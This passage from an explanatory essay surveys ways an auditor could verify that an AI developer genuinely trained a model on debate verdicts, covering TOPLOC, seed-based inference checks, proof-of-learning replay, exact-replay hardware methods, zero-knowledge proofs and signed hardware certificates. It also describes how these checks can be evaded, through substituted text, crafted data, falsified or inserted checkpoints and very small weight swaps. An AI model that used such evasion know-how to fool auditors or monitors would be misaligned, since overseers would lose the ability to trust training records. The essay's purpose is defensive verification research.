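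The check made no errors in the experiments, but its limits were chosen after looking at the same measurements, so the perfect score probably overstates its accuracy. The hardware tests used responses to 400 prompts from each of three models. Even with no false alarms in those 1,200 responses, the true rate could still be about 0.25%, and an auditor could then expect roughly one false alarm in a sample of 459.

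Storage would be no obstacle for debate training. If the debaters write 20,000 tokens per debate, the saved values for 500,000 debates would take up about 81 gigabytes, less than half the size of a checkpoint.

TOPLOC's weaknesses are more concerning. It might not distinguish neighboring checkpoints in reinforcement learning, which differ by a single policy update. Ong and colleagues found that it separates 8-bit from 16-bit arithmetic by only a small margin, and they warn that slight changes to a model's weights are much harder to detect than a different model. TOPLOC also shows only that the declared model *processed* the text, so a developer could have a small model write the speeches and then run them once through the declared model.

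Jaghouar and colleagues used TOPLOC on their contributors' rollouts and added a test for this trick. If a small model wrote the text, the large one would assign some of the tokens very low probabilities, and the distribution of probabilities would have two peaks instead of one. Saving the values slowed generation by about 1%, and checking could be up to 100 times as fast as generating. Contributors didn't know which rollouts would be checked, so they had a reason to be honest in all of them.

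Newer methods use the seed to leave less room for cheating. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to stop someone from hiding stolen model weights in ordinary-looking answers. Text generation is nearly deterministic given the seed, so a checker who knows the seed can predict which token the model should have chosen for most tokens. Rinberg and colleagues think it is easy enough to arrange for the checker to know it. A small model's speeches would contain many tokens that the declared model would not have picked with that seed.

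Cankaya argues that a checker can reproduce the original calculation exactly if the developer records the chip type, the weights, how the model was split across chips, the software versions and the number of requests processed together. Only the number of requests changes during normal text generation. Cankaya demonstrated this with a model of 4 billion parameters, using a program that imitates the original chip's rounding. The program is a proof of concept and still needs work to make it fast.

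### From verdicts to weights

An auditor who has re-run the debates knows that they happened, but the developer may have discarded the verdicts. To check whether the verdicts were used in training, the auditor can replay a policy update. The auditor starts from the checkpoint before the update, trains on the recorded debates and verdicts, and compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint. If the developer instead used scores from a reward model that takes less compute, the two checkpoints should differ.

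This idea comes from proof-of-learning, a scheme that researchers proposed in 2021 for showing that someone had really done the work of training a model. The trainer saves checkpoints along the way, and the checker repeats the training between a few of them. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data*, give a formula for comparing the results. In simplified notation, it is

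error = ‖W′ − W₁‖ / [(‖W′ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖) / 2]

W₀ is the starting checkpoint, W₁ is the reported next checkpoint and W′ is the replayed one. The error is the distance between W₁ and W′ divided by their average distance from W₀, and the segment passes if the error is below an agreed limit.

Other researchers soon found ways for a trainer to cheat. The trainer could construct data to move the weights toward a chosen checkpoint, or pick a convenient starting point. It could also falsify a modest share of the checkpoints and hope that the checker replayed only the others.

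Choi and colleagues respond to the first two attacks by tying the starting weights and the order of the data to a hash of the dataset, so changing any piece of data would change both. To find false checkpoints with little compute, they use the fact that a model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it. The auditor can compare how well each checkpoint predicts a small sample of the data it supposedly learned from with how well it predicts a sample of unused data. They estimate that these tests take 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any replays.

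The tests can also detect trainers who claim to have used more data than they did, including safety data. In experiments with GPT-2, an older language model with 124 million parameters, Choi and colleagues left 5%, 50% or 95% of the data out of part of the training. Using 1% of the data, they could distinguish these cases from honest training. The test gives only an upper limit on how much data is missing, so they recommend replaying any part of the training that looks suspicious.

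They also state that their protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the data don't exist until the model generates them and the trainer can't fix their order in advance. Re-running debates may partly fill this gap. A developer can't choose convenient data if every speech must match what the previous checkpoint would write given an assigned question and seed. The developer could still choose which debates to keep, so it should commit to the filtering rule too. None of the works cited here tested this combination.

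### One false link

Random sampling works for debates because a developer gains little by faking just a few. It works less well for checkpoints, where one false link may be enough to substitute a different model. Suppose the developer runs 999 genuine debate updates and, in the last one, swaps in the weights of a model that it trained on scores that took little compute to produce. Replaying 44 of the 1,000 updates, chosen at random, would catch the swap only 4.4% of the time.

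The auditor should therefore measure how far the weights moved in *every* update, which requires no training. Choi and colleagues found that joining two separate GPT-2 training runs produced an obvious jump in the weights. A developer could hide the jump by inserting artificial checkpoints between the two models, but this would create many more false links. If the swap was as large as 100 ordinary updates, hiding it would take about 100 false links out of 1,000, and 44 random replays would have a 99% chance of finding at least one. A very small swap could still escape both the measurements and the replays.

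The chain also has to reach the model that customers use. A developer could finish the debate training, return to an earlier checkpoint and continue from there. Even if it keeps the debate-trained weights, later training could undo some of the effect of the debates. Developers also often convert the final weights to a lower precision before release. The auditor therefore needs the hash of the released weights and a record of every step after the last debate.

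Replaying updates takes more compute than re-running debates, because the auditor must process the entire batch to get a comparable result. One update in the example takes 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about 4.2 H100-hours. Replaying 44 would take 185 H100-hours and cost about $560. The auditor also needs the running averages that the optimizer keeps for each weight, which could bring each starting checkpoint to more than a terabyte.

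### Controlling the noise in training

A replay that tolerates small differences may miss the substitution the auditor is looking for. If the lower-compute reward model agrees with the debate judge in 95% of cases, the two sets of scores could produce very similar updates. Before relying on a tolerance, the auditor should replay one update several times with the true verdicts and several times with 5% of them changed. If the two sets of results overlap, the test can't detect that level of substitution.

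Exact replay would avoid the problem, because a single changed verdict should change the hash of the new weights. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) achieved exact replay across three types of Nvidia chip. The trainer calculates at a higher precision than the model needs and rounds the result after each operation, which removes most of the differences between chips. Sometimes the results from two chips still fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so the trainer records which way it rounded and the auditor rounds the same way.

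In tests of this method on an image model with 23 million parameters and on GPT-2 (117 million by the paper's count), the auditor's weights matched the trainer's exactly. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The rounding records for GPT-2 took up about 20 megabytes per training step, although the auditor needed only about 20 of the millions of entries.

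Those records could become very large in a large run. If they grow with the number of tokens, layers and values per layer, one update in the debate example would need roughly 30 terabytes. But on a single type of chip, Srivastava and colleagues could repeat training exactly without such records by fixing the software version and random seed and using deterministic operations. An auditor who replays updates on the same type of chip as the developer might therefore not need the records. It is less clear whether this would work for an update spread over hundreds of chips, because Srivastava and colleagues left distributed training to future work.

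### Zero-knowledge proofs and hardware certificates

A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer prove that a computation gave a certain result without showing the auditor the weights or the text. For language models, the best-known system is zkLLM. It works on models with 13 billion parameters, and Cankaya puts the time to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens at 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100, an older chip than the H100. (Ong and colleagues give 986 seconds to generate the proof and 803 to check it.)

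The computation needed depends greatly on what the proof covers. Ong and colleagues assume a separate proof for each new token and calculate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days. Cankaya assumes the proof covers one pass over the finished text. On that basis, 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce enough proofs each day to show with 95% confidence that at most 0.028% of the answers broke the rules.

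Proving 459 debates could take almost as many chip-hours as holding all 500,000. Cankaya expects proof time to grow with the square root of model size, so a 100-billion-parameter model would take about 2.8 times as long as a 13-billion one. If proof time also grows in proportion to the length of the text, proving a 60,000-token debate would take about 18 A100-hours, and proving 459 would take around 8,300. These proofs also use whole-number arithmetic, so they apply to a close approximation of the original calculation. Reproducing a chip's exact rounding inside a proof is still an open problem, according to Cankaya.

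Proofs of training are further behind. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that needed 22 minutes to prove one step of training on 16 images, for a model of about 10 million parameters. Their own method took 6 seconds for the same step. A policy update in the debate example involves 10 million tokens and 10,000 times as many parameters.

Signed hardware certificates are closer to practical use. In a protected mode, an AI chip can use a secret key stored inside it to sign a statement about the code it is running. In principle, a developer could obtain certificates for every update, which would cover the whole chain instead of a sample. The auditor would still have to read the program to confirm that the rewards came from the debate verdicts.

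The H100's Confidential Computing mode already offers this, but Srivastava and colleagues note that it slows training and that clients lose all security guarantees if an attacker extracts the key from even one chip. Cankaya doesn't want rival governments to rely on certificates, because neither would trust the manufacturer to resist the other. But certificates may be good enough for a company's claim about its own product when combined with random replays, especially if extracting a key would cost more than the debates.

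### Asynchronous training

Replay is harder when training is asynchronous, with rollouts and updates running at the same time. In *INTELLECT-2*, the rollouts came from slightly older weights than the ones being trained, and contributors could join or leave at any time. Jaghouar and colleagues checked the rollouts but ran the updates on central machines they controlled and trusted. An auditor whose concern is the developer itself needs to check those central machines.

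To replay an asynchronous update, the auditor must know which debates it included, in what order, and which checkpoint wrote each speech. If the system changes the weights halfway through an answer, the record must also show at which token. Developers could log all of this, but the studies described here did not test whether an auditor could then reproduce the updates accurately enough to notice that other scores had been substituted for the debate verdicts. Researchers could test this by training the same model asynchronously, once with real debate verdicts and once with scores from a reward model that takes little compute, and measuring how often an auditor could tell from replay which ones the developer had used.

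The debates could have been useless even if every replay matches, because a replay also reproduces any mistakes in how they were set up. The developer might have told the critic to agree with most answers, chosen questions that the judge could answer without help, or used a judge that always preferred the longer speech. Someone who understands the subject has to read the sampled debates, check the instructions, and test the judge on questions with known answers to see whether the arguments help it answer correctly.
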